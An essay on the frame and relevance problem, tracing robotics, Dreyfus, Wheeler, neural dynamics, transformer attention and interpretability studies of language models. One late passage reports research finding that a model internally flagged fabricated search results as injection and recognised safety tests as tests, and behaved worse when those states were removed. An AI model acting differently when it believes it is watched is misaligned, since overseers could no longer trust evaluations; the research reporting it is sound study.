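Unlike the cricket robot, which keeps no record of its surroundings, a robot that Nicolas Franceschini and two colleagues described in 1992 uses representations. It has to reach a light without hitting anything. Its main visual system, partly modelled on a fly's compound eye, consists of detectors that respond only to motion, so the robot is blind when it stands still. As it moves, the edges of nearby objects shift across its view, and it uses these shifts to work out the direction of each obstacle. It records the directions in a temporary map centred on itself. A second visual system supplies the direction of the light. The robot combines the two in another temporary map and chooses the heading closest to the light that avoids every obstacle. It then moves, which produces the shifts it needs to make the next map.

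Suppose the light is straight ahead, and an obstacle blocks every direction from 10 degrees left to 5 degrees right. The robot will head slightly more than 5 degrees to the right. If the obstacle is a chair, the map contains only a range of directions to avoid, not the chair's shape, its position in the room or the fact that it is a chair.

Wheeler calls this map an action-oriented representation, a term he adapts from the philosopher Andy Clark. It serves one kind of action, locates things relative to the agent, and makes sense only in the context the mechanism was built for. The map does represent something, because it guides the robot by standing for obstacles. However, nothing in the robot represents its context, which is that it is trying to reach a light and that collisions are bad, so the robot needs no further rule to determine whether that context applies. The map would be useless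 for pushing the chair under a table.

Other robots keep such representations for longer. Cappuccio and Wheeler, in *Ground-Level Intelligence*, describe Toto, a robot Maja Mataric built to find its way around an office. If Toto keeps detecting something close on its right while its compass reading stays the same, it stores that pattern as a landmark, in effect "wall on the right". It links its landmarks into a network and later follows routes through it, although nobody could use the network to calculate the distance to, say, the snack bar.

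### Robots whose designers settled what could matter

In 1986 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, criticised robots that planned their movements from an internal description of the world. His own robots continually consulted their sensors instead, so in effect the world served as its own model. He later claimed that this was how one of his simulated robots coped with the frame problem, because it had no internal description that could go out of date. This deals with part of the problem, since a robot that looks again doesn't have to infer whether a chair is still where it was. But something still has to determine which of the things it senses should affect what it does.

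Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, wrote a program called Pengi to play a computer game in which the player and penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represented roles, such as "the block near enough to kick", instead of tracking each block as a separate object. Different blocks could fill a role at different times, and a rule linked each role to a response. Agre took the idea from Heidegger's view that people busy with a task deal with things in terms of what those things are for.

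In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) calls Brooks's approach an important advance and admits that Agre had understood part of Heidegger better than he had. But he argues that both programmes "finesse" the relevance problem rather than solve it. Neither system learns. Brooks's robots respond to a small, fixed set of features their sensors can pick up, and Pengi's programmers decided in advance everything that could matter in the game and what to do about it.

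The charge is accurate, and it also applies to the cricket robot and the light-seeking robot. But these machines don't leave relevance out altogether, because a female cricket who walks towards a male is responding to what matters in her situation, even though evolution settled long ago what that is. We can't use these machines to explain how an agent copes when different things start to matter.

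Brooks and Dennett hoped to get much further with Cog, a humanoid robot that would talk, handle objects and protect itself. According to Dreyfus, Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that the project had been short of graduate students and had progressed more slowly than expected. Dreyfus blames the assumption that human intelligence is insect intelligence with more added. His brother had mocked similar reasoning in early AI by comparing it to the claim that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. One project's failure is weak evidence either way, although Brooks himself wondered whether roboticists were missing something fundamental about living systems.

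### Why more mechanisms are not enough

An engineer could try to cover more contexts by putting more mechanisms into one machine, but the mechanisms can interfere with each other. In *Integrating sensorimotor systems in a robot model of cricket behavior*, Webb and Harrison asked whether simple mechanisms could combine to produce more complex behaviour. They began by adding a visual reflex to the sound-tracking robot. Many insects have this reflex, which turns them to follow any rotation of the scene around them and keeps them on course when something pushes them aside. Whenever the robot turned towards the song, the scene rotated, and the reflex turned the robot back.

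They solved this by switching off the visual reflex while the robot turned towards the sound. To test the combination, they ran the robot's left motor 20% faster than the right, so that the robot tended to veer to one side. With sound tracking alone, it reached the speaker in five of ten trials. With the visual reflex as well, its paths were about as good as those of a robot without the fault.

The solution worked because the designers knew what both reflexes were for and could give one priority. A machine with 10 mechanisms has 45 pairs that might interfere, and one with 100 has 4,950. Designers could avoid considering every pair by letting the strongest response win, but the strength of a response, like a score in the global workspace, may not follow the context.

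Even a perfect set of priorities would not cover situations that nobody foresaw. A special-purpose mechanism is selective because it responds only to its own cue. In a new kind of situation, there may be no mechanism that responds, or one may respond when it shouldn't. For example, if a police officer is directing traffic at an accident, a habit of stopping at red lights will override the officer's signals unless whoever set the priorities thought of police officers.

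Wheeler therefore claims only that special-purpose couplings may solve the intra-context problem. He finds it mysterious how any collection of them could solve the inter-context problem. Wong's 2006 review of Wheeler's book *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* was more critical. Wong thought that action-oriented representations suited specific tasks, but that everyday tasks are always connected to one another. He argued that either these representations work only under laboratory conditions or Wheeler has to define a context more clearly.

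The philosopher Erik Rietveld doubts that the two problems are separate. Cappuccio and Wheeler discuss his example of utilization behaviour, a neurological disorder in which patients cannot help using whatever is in front of them. A patient might see a bed in someone else's house and start making it. Rietveld infers that even acting well within one context depends on sensitivity to the wider situation. Cappuccio and Wheeler draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the patient goes wrong because the boundary between making beds and everything else has collapsed, so healthy people must have such a boundary. On either view, a mechanism that makes beds perfectly also needs something to prevent it from making them when the situation is wrong.

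### Parts that keep changing one another

Wheeler suggests that the missing ability is continuous reciprocal causation, another of Clark's terms. In a system with this property, each part influences and is influenced by many others, and its contribution may change radically over time. The light-seeking robot lacks this property. Its parts have fixed roles: one maps the obstacles, another uses the map to choose a heading, and a third turns the heading into movement.

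Wheeler's main illustration is the GasNet, a type of artificial neural network that Phil Husbands and colleagues introduced in 1998. In most artificial networks of the time, a neuron could only excite or inhibit the particular neurons it was connected to. A neuron in a GasNet can also release a simulated gas, which spreads through the surrounding space and changes how the neurons there respond. In simplified form,

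output = f(k × input),

where f is a fixed function and k controls how strongly the neuron reacts. If k is close to zero, the neuron barely reacts to its input, but if k is large, the same input may have a strong effect. Gas changes k throughout a region. This alters the activity of the neurons there, which alters how much gas they release, which changes k again. A small network with fixed wiring can therefore behave like several different networks in turn.

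There is little evidence that this helps with new contexts. Husbands and his colleagues used evolutionary algorithms, which vary a population of designs and keep the most successful, to produce GasNets that controlled robots. The tasks were simple ones in which a robot had to reach a target or tell one thing from another. Many of the successful networks had only a few visual receptors and neurons, and some used groups of neurons that oscillated at a rate set partly by the spread of gas. So evolution can make use of this sort of feedback. But the experimenters chose each task and selection fitted the network to it, so the results don't show that a GasNet can cope with a context it did not evolve for.

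Wheeler admits that the evidence is "far from decisive". His proposal also depends on selection or learning having tuned the system appropriately, which hides most of the difficulty. The winds and pressures in a hurricane continually change one another too, but a hurricane does not adapt to anything. Continuous reciprocal causation might explain how a system can reorganise itself thoroughly enough to deal with a new context, but not why the new organisation would be the one the context requires.

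### The rabbit's olfactory bulb

Dreyfus looks for the answer in the brain. The neuroscientist Walter Freeman developed a model of how rabbits learn smells from years of studying them while they were alert and moving. As Dreyfus describes the model, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food. Connections then strengthen between neurons that were active together in the olfactory bulb, which receives signals from the nose, depending on how well the food satisfied the rabbit's need. The next time the rabbit is hungry and meets a similar smell, the whole bulb goes into a state of chaotic activity, then moves towards a stable pattern, as a ball rolls towards the bottom of a bowl.

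The stable pattern is called an "attractor", and the states that lead to it form its "basin". A rabbit that has learned several kinds of smell has several basins, which together make up a landscape. The incoming smell determines which basin the bulb enters and then has no further role. According to Freeman, the resulting pattern reflects what the smell means to the rabbit, given its past experience, and not the smell itself. If he is right, the brain does not start with a neutral description of the smell and add significance later, so one premise of the regress is false.

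Freeman observed that when a rabbit learned to respond to a new odour, its patterns of brain activity for all the other odours changed too, including those unrelated to the lesson. He contrasts this with computer memory, where storing a new item leaves the old ones unchanged. For Dreyfus, this is how experience changes the way the whole world looks to an animal, so that the relevant things stand out without any search.

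Dreyfus extends the model to changes of context by drawing on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who wrote that things at the edge of our attention can "summon" us. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom, but feels drawn to open the windows when the room gets too warm. Dreyfus suggests that other situations that have mattered in the past also remain at the edge of a person's experience and can draw them in. Freeman thought that the whole landscape collapses and forms again with every sniff. Dreyfus supposes that in people this happens with every shift of attention, which would keep the brain from getting stuck in one context.

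This explains how people return to familiar contexts better than how they cope with new ones. On Dreyfus's account, people respond only to changes that have proved significant in the past, and are summoned only by situations that have been relevant before. In one of his own examples, someone betting on a race normally considers the horse's age, jockey and past performance, but an allergy to goldenrod could also matter. An experienced gambler who hears about the allergy will see why it matters, even if no allergy has ever affected one of their bets. Perhaps the gambler applies what they know about hay fever to horses, but the model then has to explain how, which is a large part of the inter-context problem.

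Freeman's evidence comes from animals learning to respond to stimuli such as smells, which is also far from open-ended human life. He did not claim to know in detail how strengthened connections give rise to attractors. Dreyfus adds that the model needs a further theory of learning from reward to explain how the rabbit approaches the carrot and eats it. Dreyfus also did not expect engineers to build a humanlike machine from the model. Things matter to people because of their bodies, needs and culture, and he thought there was no chance of programming all of that.

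### Whether representations belong in the basic account

Dreyfus and Wheeler agree more than their exchange might suggest. Wheeler accepts that the brain as Freeman describes it is probably a case of continuous reciprocal causation, and that this process does not involve representations. He reasons that a representation needs one part of a system to produce it and another to use it, as with the map in the light-seeking robot. If each part's role depends on many others and keeps changing, nobody can identify a producer or a user. A system might still alternate between this kind of organisation and one that uses representations. Husbands told Wheeler that some GasNets seemed to do this, based on a preliminary analysis.

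They disagree about whether anything else belongs at the basic level. Dreyfus holds that all skilled activity, including the deliberate repair of a broken tool, depends on a general familiarity with the world that he calls background coping. In his view, this involves no representations. He argues that a system with action-oriented representations is no better off than one with beliefs, because it must still find the currently relevant ones among all the representations it has or could produce.

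Wheeler concedes that he neglected background coping, but he denies that his representations give rise to the relevance problem. In his account, special-purpose coupling deals with relevance within a context, whether or not it contains representations, and continuous reciprocal causation explains how an agent moves between contexts. He regards the two mechanisms as equally basic, whereas Dreyfus thinks continuous reciprocal causation explains both abilities.

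Wheeler has the better argument about representations. Dreyfus assumes that the system has to choose from a stock of representations, but the light-seeking robot has no such stock. It makes the one map it needs and replaces it after the next movement. A robot with a hundred such mechanisms would need some way to choose which to run, but so would a robot with a hundred reflexes and no maps. Webb and Harrison's two reflexes interfered with each other even though neither represented anything. The difficulty comes from the variety of contexts, so removing the representations would not solve it.

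Cappuccio and Wheeler go further and argue that representations can help an agent change context. King George VI, who had a severe stutter, repeated tongue twisters before announcing on the radio that Britain was entering the Second World War. His history and surroundings discouraged him from speaking, so a theory in which situations draw people into action has trouble explaining why he spoke. Cappuccio and Wheeler think he used the routine to put himself into a more favourable context. They count such routines as signs, along with detour notices and the smell of a cake that is almost done. A sign points to a context without describing it in full, much as an encyclopedia can contain its own index but not a complete copy of itself.

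The example shows that an agent can deliberately bring about a context it already knows how to handle. It is less helpful for understanding unfamiliar contexts, because the King knew what his tongue twisters were for and drivers know what a detour notice means. Cappuccio and Wheeler say that anything in a situation can become a sign, but this does not explain why the smell of the cake becomes one and the hum of the refrigerator does not.

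### Representations made for the occasion

French and Anselme (1999), in *Interactively converging on context-sensitive representations*, accept that the frame problem arises from the use of representations but reject Dreyfus's remedy. They imagine inviting a friend for a drink at seven. He agrees to come unless his wife has made other plans, the bar no longer exists, he is killed on the way, or a meteorite destroys the earth. Only the first condition sounds normal, but each of the others would be reasonable in some context. In London in 1942, he might well have mentioned the risk of being killed on the way.

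French and Anselme propose that a person's representation of their situation emerges for the occasion, rather than being retrieved as a finished description. It comes from a continual interaction between working memory (what the person has in mind), long-term memory and perception. For example, the thought of walking to a bar might bring up the weather in peacetime but air raids in 1942. They claim that only representations of this kind avoid a combinatorial explosion, in which the possibilities multiply until no one could consider them all. *Why Children Don't have to Solve the Frame Problems* makes the related claim that frame problems arise only for theories in which representations encode whatever they correspond to.

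French and Anselme also think that higher forms of thought, such as considering how things might have been different, need internal representations. Here they identify a real limit of the robots and the rabbit, which mostly respond to things that are present. The friend cannot sense the wife's plans for the evening from the telephone, and the meteorite may not exist. To take account of them, he needs an internal state that stands for them. Dreyfus could accept this, since he allows that people use representations when they stop to solve a problem. But planning an evening is an ordinary activity, and it depends on relevance just as much as using a hammer does.

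A system that makes a representation for the occasion doesn't have to find the right one among many ready-made ones, but it still has to select what goes into it. The interaction that French and Anselme describe could do this gradually, with each thing that comes to mind affecting what comes next. Selecting this way need not start a regress, just as a program can weigh the evidence for a face without first recognising the face. How well the system selects will depend on which memories the present situation brings up, and these associations presumably come from experience. Londoners, for example, had far more of them by 1942, after many air raids, than the very few they had on the night of the first raid.

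## How a trained language model weighs its context

A language model does something like what French and Anselme proposed. It starts with the same list of numbers for every occurrence of the word "bank", then changes the list based on the surrounding words. After enough processing, the bank of a river and a bank that lends money have quite different lists, though no engineer wrote rules for telling them apart.

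How a trained language model weighs its context depends largely on attention. Attention is the main innovation of the transformer, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Most language models are now transformers.

### How attention works

Each token's list of numbers is its vector. An attention "head" multiplies this vector by three tables of numbers that training has fixed, which gives the token three further vectors. One token's query and another's key together determine how much the second token affects the first. A token's value is what it contributes to the tokens it affects. The formula for the whole operation is

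attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. The ᵀ turns the rows of K into columns, so QKᵀ contains one number for every pair of tokens. This number is the dot product of a query and a key, which the head computes by multiplying their first entries together, then their second entries, and so on, and adding up the results. A large dot product means a good match. Each query or key has d entries. Longer vectors tend to produce larger dot products, and dividing by √d keeps the scores in a range where training works well.

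Softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight on item i = e^(score of i) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all items), where e ≈ 2.718.

Multiplying by V then gives a weighted average of the values, which the model uses to update the token's vector.

Suppose that in "the river flooded the bank", only "river" and one other word can affect the new vector for "bank". If the queries and keys have 64 entries and the dot product for "river" is 16, its score is 16/√64 = 2. If the other word scores 0, the weight on "river" is e²/(e² + e⁰), or about 0.88, and the other word gets about 0.12. The new vector for "bank" therefore comes mostly from "river".

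In a longer sentence with 21 other words that all score 0, the weight on "river" falls to 7.39/28.39, or 0.26. Each of the other words gets less than 0.04, but together they get 0.74. Many irrelevant words can therefore outweigh a relevant one, even when each gets little weight.

Real models can avoid this by learning to give relevant words much higher scores. With a score of 6, "river" would keep a weight of 0.95 against the same 21 words. It would need a score of about 13.7 to keep a weight of 0.9 against 100,000 words with scores of 0. Models also have many heads, which can respond to different things. OpenAI's GPT-3, which Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) describe in detail in *Transforming Agency*, has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, or 9,216 in total. Some heads may connect a verb to a distant subject, and others may connect the steps of a recipe, although researchers only partly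 know what each head does.

Attention moves information between tokens, and a second component in each layer applies what the model learned in training. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a GPT model that continues "Elephants don't play" with "chess". Nothing in those words suggests chess, but Rodney Brooks wrote a well-known paper called *Elephants Don't Play Chess*.

### Why the regress does not arise

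The first vector for "bank" is the same in every text, so it is what Wheeler calls a context-free element. A transformer gives it significance through a fixed calculation, much like the program that multiplied the odds of a face. Because it doesn't look up a rule to do this, it needs no further rule for selecting rules.

The calculation also takes a fixed number of sequential steps. Each head compares all the tokens in parallel, and GPT-3 produces its probabilities for the next token after 96 layers, whatever the text is about. A head that compares each of 2,048 tokens with itself and every earlier token makes about 2.1 million comparisons. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons but adds no layers.

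A transformer still processes everything in its context window, including what doesn't matter, but unlike Dennett's R2D1, it does so all at once and with little enough computation that it can act.

Several layers can also combine facts that are relevant only together. If a text contains the facts of the football example, one layer can connect the friend's habits with the team's win, and a later layer can use the result to help answer a question about beer in the fridge. The model doesn't have to list every pair and triple of facts first.

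The number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can take before it produces a token. Developers now train many models to write out intermediate steps, which then become part of the text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that this allows models to solve problems that need too many successive steps for one pass. Writing out steps also brings back a version of Fodor's "Hamlet's problem", since a model that can keep writing needs a way to determine when to stop. Training settles this too, because the model learns when to produce a marker that ends the text.

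### What the weighing leaves open

Attention avoids the regress, but it does not guarantee that the weights are right. At an accident, a model could weigh the red light more heavily than the police officer without any error in the calculation. Training set the numbers that produce queries and keys, and so it also set the model's standard of relevance. That standard is far more flexible than a smoke alarm's, because the same numbers give different weights in different texts. But it is still a fixed function, and like any built-in shortcut, it could work well in familiar situations and badly elsewhere. Researchers can test for one kind of failure by adding irrelevant text to a problem.

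Attention also works only on what is in the context window. General knowledge can come from the model's weights, but the particular facts of a situation usually have to be in the text. If an agent is clearing space on a server, and the only sign that a folder matters is in a file it hasn't opened, attention can't take that sign into account. The agent could open the file, but it would first need a reason to choose that one from perhaps thousands, which is the relevance problem again.

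### Learning from the text in the window

A fixed function can still behave as if it had learned something new. In in-context learning, the contents of a model's context window change its behaviour while its weights stay the same. For example, a user might give a model a few invented words with their English meanings, then ask it to translate a sentence using them. The examples alter the vectors of later tokens, so those tokens have different queries and keys, and the model weighs the text differently. Similarly, a model that reads that police are waving cars through red lights tonight could give the lights less weight.

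Millière and Buckner discuss an experiment in which Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer to learn in this way. The model trained on many small, randomly generated languages instead of one large body of text, and had to work out the rules of each from a few examples. It then followed instructions in new languages as accurately as people did, and made some of the same mistakes. Critics found that it failed when instructions called for more repetitions than it had seen in training, and that arbitrary changes in how words matched meanings also affected it. The model could learn new languages from its context, but its training limited which kinds.

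The same doubt applies to larger models. Nunes and Antunes (2024) argue in *Machines of Meaning* that people overestimate how well language models learn from few or no examples, because training data often include the tasks used as tests. If a model has seen thousands of translation exercises, three examples may only indicate which familiar task to perform. This is still useful, but it is closer to recognising a context than to adapting to a new one.

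Dreyfus thought recognition was not enough and that each significant experience should also reshape the whole system, as learning a smell does in Freeman's model of the rabbit. A language model has two processes that each do part of this. Training adjusts weights throughout the network, so what the model learns about one word can affect its response to many others. But training usually ends before people use the model, and the weights then stay frozen. In-context learning continues during use, and a single sentence can affect how the model processes everything after it. That effect ends when the sentence leaves the context window, whereas the rabbit keeps what it has learned.

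Barandiaran and Almendros compare such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and depends on notes and photographs. A temporary change may be enough to get past one accident, but an agent whose job lasts months needs notes, and it has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter.

### Inferring who wrote the text

A trained language model applies a fixed function to changing text. Predicting that text may require some representation of the situation behind it, although the model could simply respond to each arrangement of words without representing the context, as an expert driver perhaps responds to a wet road.

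Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, claimed that models sometimes infer an approximate version of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this inferred state then influences the text they produce. A model's training text comes from many people who disagree, so it has no consistent point of view as a whole, but a single document usually does because one person wrote it for some purpose. After the words "the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model will predict the next words better if it infers what else such a writer probably believes.

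Andreas illustrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict the text without author labels. After five tokens, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set the initial state to the average for the first type of author, the network produced that author's statements 89% of the time.

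He also cited a 2017 experiment on a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its neurons indicated whether a review was positive or negative, and predicted the ratings of film reviews with 92% accuracy, although the network was trained without ratings. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews.

Both networks used an older design than the transformer and worked in restricted worlds. The encyclopedia had only three kinds of author, and a reader could identify them by which statements occurred together. Andreas acknowledged that the models of 2022 often failed to keep a writer's beliefs coherent. His experiments showed that predicting text can produce a representation of something the text never states, but not that a model could represent a kind of author it had never met.

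### Reading and changing internal states

Researchers need to distinguish internal states that represent something from those that merely carry a trace of it. Millière and Buckner set out two widely accepted conditions for representation. The state must reliably carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information. To test the first condition, researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to read the information from the model's activity. To test the second, they change the state and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

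Millière and Buckner use the example of a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". A probe might show that a model's internal state encodes that the subject is plural. If removing that information makes the model continue with "is" instead of "are", the model was using it. It must also be possible for the state to be wrong. Millière and Buckner account for this by appealing to the state's function, which training can establish by keeping whatever helps the model succeed.

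A probe can be misleading on its own. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model treated a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements, so they were probably detecting another feature that correlated with truth in the original examples.

Interventions have given stronger results. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Later researchers could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they changed how it represented one square, it predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The model had apparently learned to represent the board, though other work suggests it used many local and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb and may not have had one coherent picture of the game.

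Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer trained on short computer programs in which one variable takes its value from another. If a program sets a to 7, b to a and c to b, the model has to trace c back to 7. The model relied on shallow shortcuts early in training, but later developed a procedure for following the chain that worked whatever the names and values were. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that language models have a similarly general mechanism for simple logical arguments, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it, especially when a valid conclusion is unbelievable. A model can therefore have the right procedure and still respond to something irrelevant, such as whether a conclusion is believable.

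### The global-workspace finding

The most extensive recent evidence comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied the company's own Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model could put into words if something called for it. They measured how a small change in the vector at one layer would alter the final vectors, from which the model calculates its next-token probabilities. They then averaged the effect over a thousand prompts:

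J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t.

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ for the token in position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Applying J(ℓ) to a vector gives a list of words that the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. The averaging excludes states that affect the output only in one particular text. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that these words describe. This part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activity at any layer.

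The J-space often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the J-space contained "spider". When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they questioned the model about a passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The model evidently used other information about the language for routine writing. Results were similar across eight passages.

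The task could also determine what entered the J-space. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, although no character counts appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared there. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65, but the same replacement did not change where it broke lines.

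Gurnee and colleagues designed these experiments to look for a global workspace, the arrangement that Shanahan and Baars had used to answer Fodor, so applying the results to the relevance problem is a matter of interpretation. Shanahan and Baars needed something to make the scores change with the context, and training seems to have supplied it here, at least in part. The model made the character count widely available only when the task required it, which is the same ability the robot with the cup and spoon needed.

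However, the researchers told the model, through their question, that the count mattered. A driver at an accident has to notice petrol on the road without being asked about it. Some other results are closer to the driver's situation. When the model read fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "injection" appeared in the J-space, although nobody had asked whether the results were genuine. In some safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" also appeared, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. Removing these representations could make the model behave badly in ways it otherwise would not.

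Being in a test is part of an agent's context in the full sense, because it affects what the agent should expect and do. These internal states carry information about the context, and changing them changes the behaviour, so they meet Millière and Buckner's first two conditions. A model that took a real emergency for a test would also seem to be in error. Learned models therefore seem to represent their context, although no engineer wrote the representations and they don't take the form of stated rules. But tests and deceptive web pages are probably familiar from training, so the results don't show that a model would form the right representation in a new kind of situation.

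Wheeler's position fits the evidence better than Dreyfus's. Some of the model's behaviour depends on representations that many processes can use, while the routine continuation in Spanish resembles a more specialised link between input and output. That link may still involve representations outside the J-space, so the Spanish case doesn't prove that skill can exist without representation.

The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues think it captures only part of the workspace. They also tested whether the same replacement, such as replacing France with China, would work across questions about capitals, languages and other facts. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength.

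In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who developed the brain-based version of the theory, call the finding a landmark. They had discussed it with a member of the team while the work was under way. About 25 concepts can be active in the J-space at once, but they suggest that many of these are facets of a single "state of mind". Further analysis found roughly six coherent ideas at a time, which changed abruptly when the topic did. This looks a little like a person moving from one context to another. Dehaene and Naccache also stress that Claude has no lasting memory of events and largely lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain.

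### Whether anything matters to the model

A model could represent its situation accurately and still have nothing at stake in it. Barandiaran and Almendros think this lack of stakes prevents language models from being agents in the full sense. They accept that transformers have upset the old division of labour, in which computers followed rules and people kept the skills that Dreyfus thought rules could not capture. But they judge agency by how a system exists rather than by what it can do.

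They illustrate it with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium continually produces the parts it is made of, which distinguishes it from its surroundings. Because it will die if this process stops, sugar is good for it and poison is bad, and it acts to get more sugar and less poison. From this they derive three conditions: an agent must maintain itself as an individual, its norms must come from that process, and it must be the main source of its own actions. A language model fails the first two, since people maintain it and an external measure of error shapes its behaviour. It partly meets the third when a harness feeds its output back to it and lets it use tools.

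This is a serious account of why things matter to living creatures, but it doesn't show that a system without needs cannot find what matters. The cricket robot needed no mate but still picked out the song. Having needs also doesn't ensure that a creature detects what affects them, since a dog may drink sweet-tasting antifreeze. The lack of needs may matter more in new situations. A hungry animal can find out whether an unfamiliar food helps, while a model in use has no measure of error unless someone provides one. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that models often correct a mistake when asked, but may not detect it otherwise.

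Other definitions of agency are less demanding. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin, who proposes that an agent is a system that can learn to choose outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet this standard. Millière and Buckner also cite Leonard Dung, who treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. On either view, a model might be enough of an agent to face the relevance problem without having the kind of life that makes things matter to a bacterium.

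### The prediction frame problem

Nunes and Antunes argue that language models have their own frame problem, because every prediction involves a probability for each token in the vocabulary. They ask how a machine could make a prediction without considering all the alternatives, much like the question in the original frame problem. They add that the vocabulary is fixed in advance, while people keep inventing words and using old ones in new ways.

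GPT-3 calculates a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, even when only a few are plausible. This is wasteful, but it is not a very strong objection to the amount of computation prediction takes, because the number of scores stays the same however complicated the situation becomes, while R2D1's list of implications had no such limit.

A model can form new words from its fixed vocabulary, because the tokens include parts of words. Nunes and Antunes reply that designers still choose the pieces, and that splitting up a word doesn't explain how a machine learns the word's meaning. But an alphabet is fixed too, and people can write any new word with it. A model can also pick up a meaning from a definition in its context window, though it will lose that meaning once the definition is no longer there.

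Their point about frozen weights is harder to answer. The world keeps changing after training ends, so a model that cannot adapt will gradually fit it less well. They want models that learn continually from experience without losing what they already know, and suggest new ways of encoding words and training methods that don't require a full set of probabilities. They concede that such methods are not yet competitive. Continual learning would let a model revise its standard of relevance, but the model would still have to identify which experiences should prompt it to do so.

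A fixed standard does little harm if it extends to situations that training never covered. Millière and Buckner describe the sceptical view that models mostly interpolate, meaning that they do well on cases similar enough to their training examples and become unreliable beyond them. Researchers can test this on smaller models, whose training text they control. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text in which each verb came right next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with subjects many words away, although matching each verb to the nearest noun would have fitted the training text just as well.

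## Why training can teach the wrong cues

Ahuja and colleagues trained models that learned the more general rule for matching verbs to subjects, although the training loss did not require it. Training rewards whatever predicts the right output on the training cases, and two rules that predict it equally well get the same loss. A shortcut cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general.

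Suppose a network has to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. It can use the animal's shape, which is right 90% of the time everywhere, because trees and fences sometimes hide part of the animal. It can also use the background. In the training photographs, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the background is right 95% of the time. In a zoo, where the ground has nothing to do with the animal, it is right only 50% of the time. If the two cues go wrong independently, the photographs divide up like this:

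| | Training | Zoo |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 85.5% | 45% |
| Only the shape right | 4.5% | 45% |
| Only the background right | 9.5% | 5% |
| Both cues wrong | 0.5% | 5% |

A network that relies on the background is 95% accurate in training but only 50% accurate in the zoo, while one that relies on the shape would be 90% accurate in both. Weighing both cues doesn't help, because when they disagree in training, the background is right about twice as often as the shape. The best policy in training is therefore to follow the background every time, which again gives 50% in the zoo.

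An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the developers test the network on original photographs they had set aside, it gets 95% again, and in a million more photographs of the same sort, the background would still be the better cue. Different photographs would help. If a fraction s of the training set came from zoos, the background would be right in (95 − 45s)% of cases, which drops below 90% once s exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. A fairly small amount of variety is enough if it breaks the link between the animal and the background.

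### Dreyfus on learning from examples

Dreyfus (1992) thought neural networks had a great advantage over hand-written rules, because nobody has to work out a theory of a skill before a network can learn it. NETtalk, an early network, learned to read English text aloud. Researchers trained it several times from different starting points and found no consistent set of features inside it that could count as a theory of pronunciation. But Dreyfus argued that the old difficulty returned when a network had to generalise.

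A network should give the same output to new inputs of the same type as its examples, but the examples don't settle what counts as the same type. The sequence 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if the rule is to double each number, and with 14 if the rule is to add 2, then 4, then 6. Most people choose 16 because they share a sense of what is simple. If a network gives 14, its designer will say it failed to generalise. Dreyfus points out that one could equally well say it generalised successfully from something else the examples had in common.

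Dreyfus traces the human sense of similarity partly to the body. For example, he thinks people normally see symmetrical objects as similar because of the kind of bodies they have. People would call a system unteachable if it treated mirror images as different but grouped together everything with a bit of red on it. Designers can rule out such generalisations by restricting what a network can learn. According to Dreyfus, this works for toy problems, but the network then has only the judgement its designer built in for one context.

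Dreyfus was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards. It needs no teacher to supply the correct answers. By 1992, a backgammon program had learned from hundreds of thousands of games against itself to play as well as a good human tournament player. Yet most situations outside such games are new in some respect, so the system must still determine which past situations they resemble. Dreyfus calls this problem the circularity of relevance. Identifying the features that matter requires knowing what sort of situation this is, which in turn requires finding the relevant past situations.

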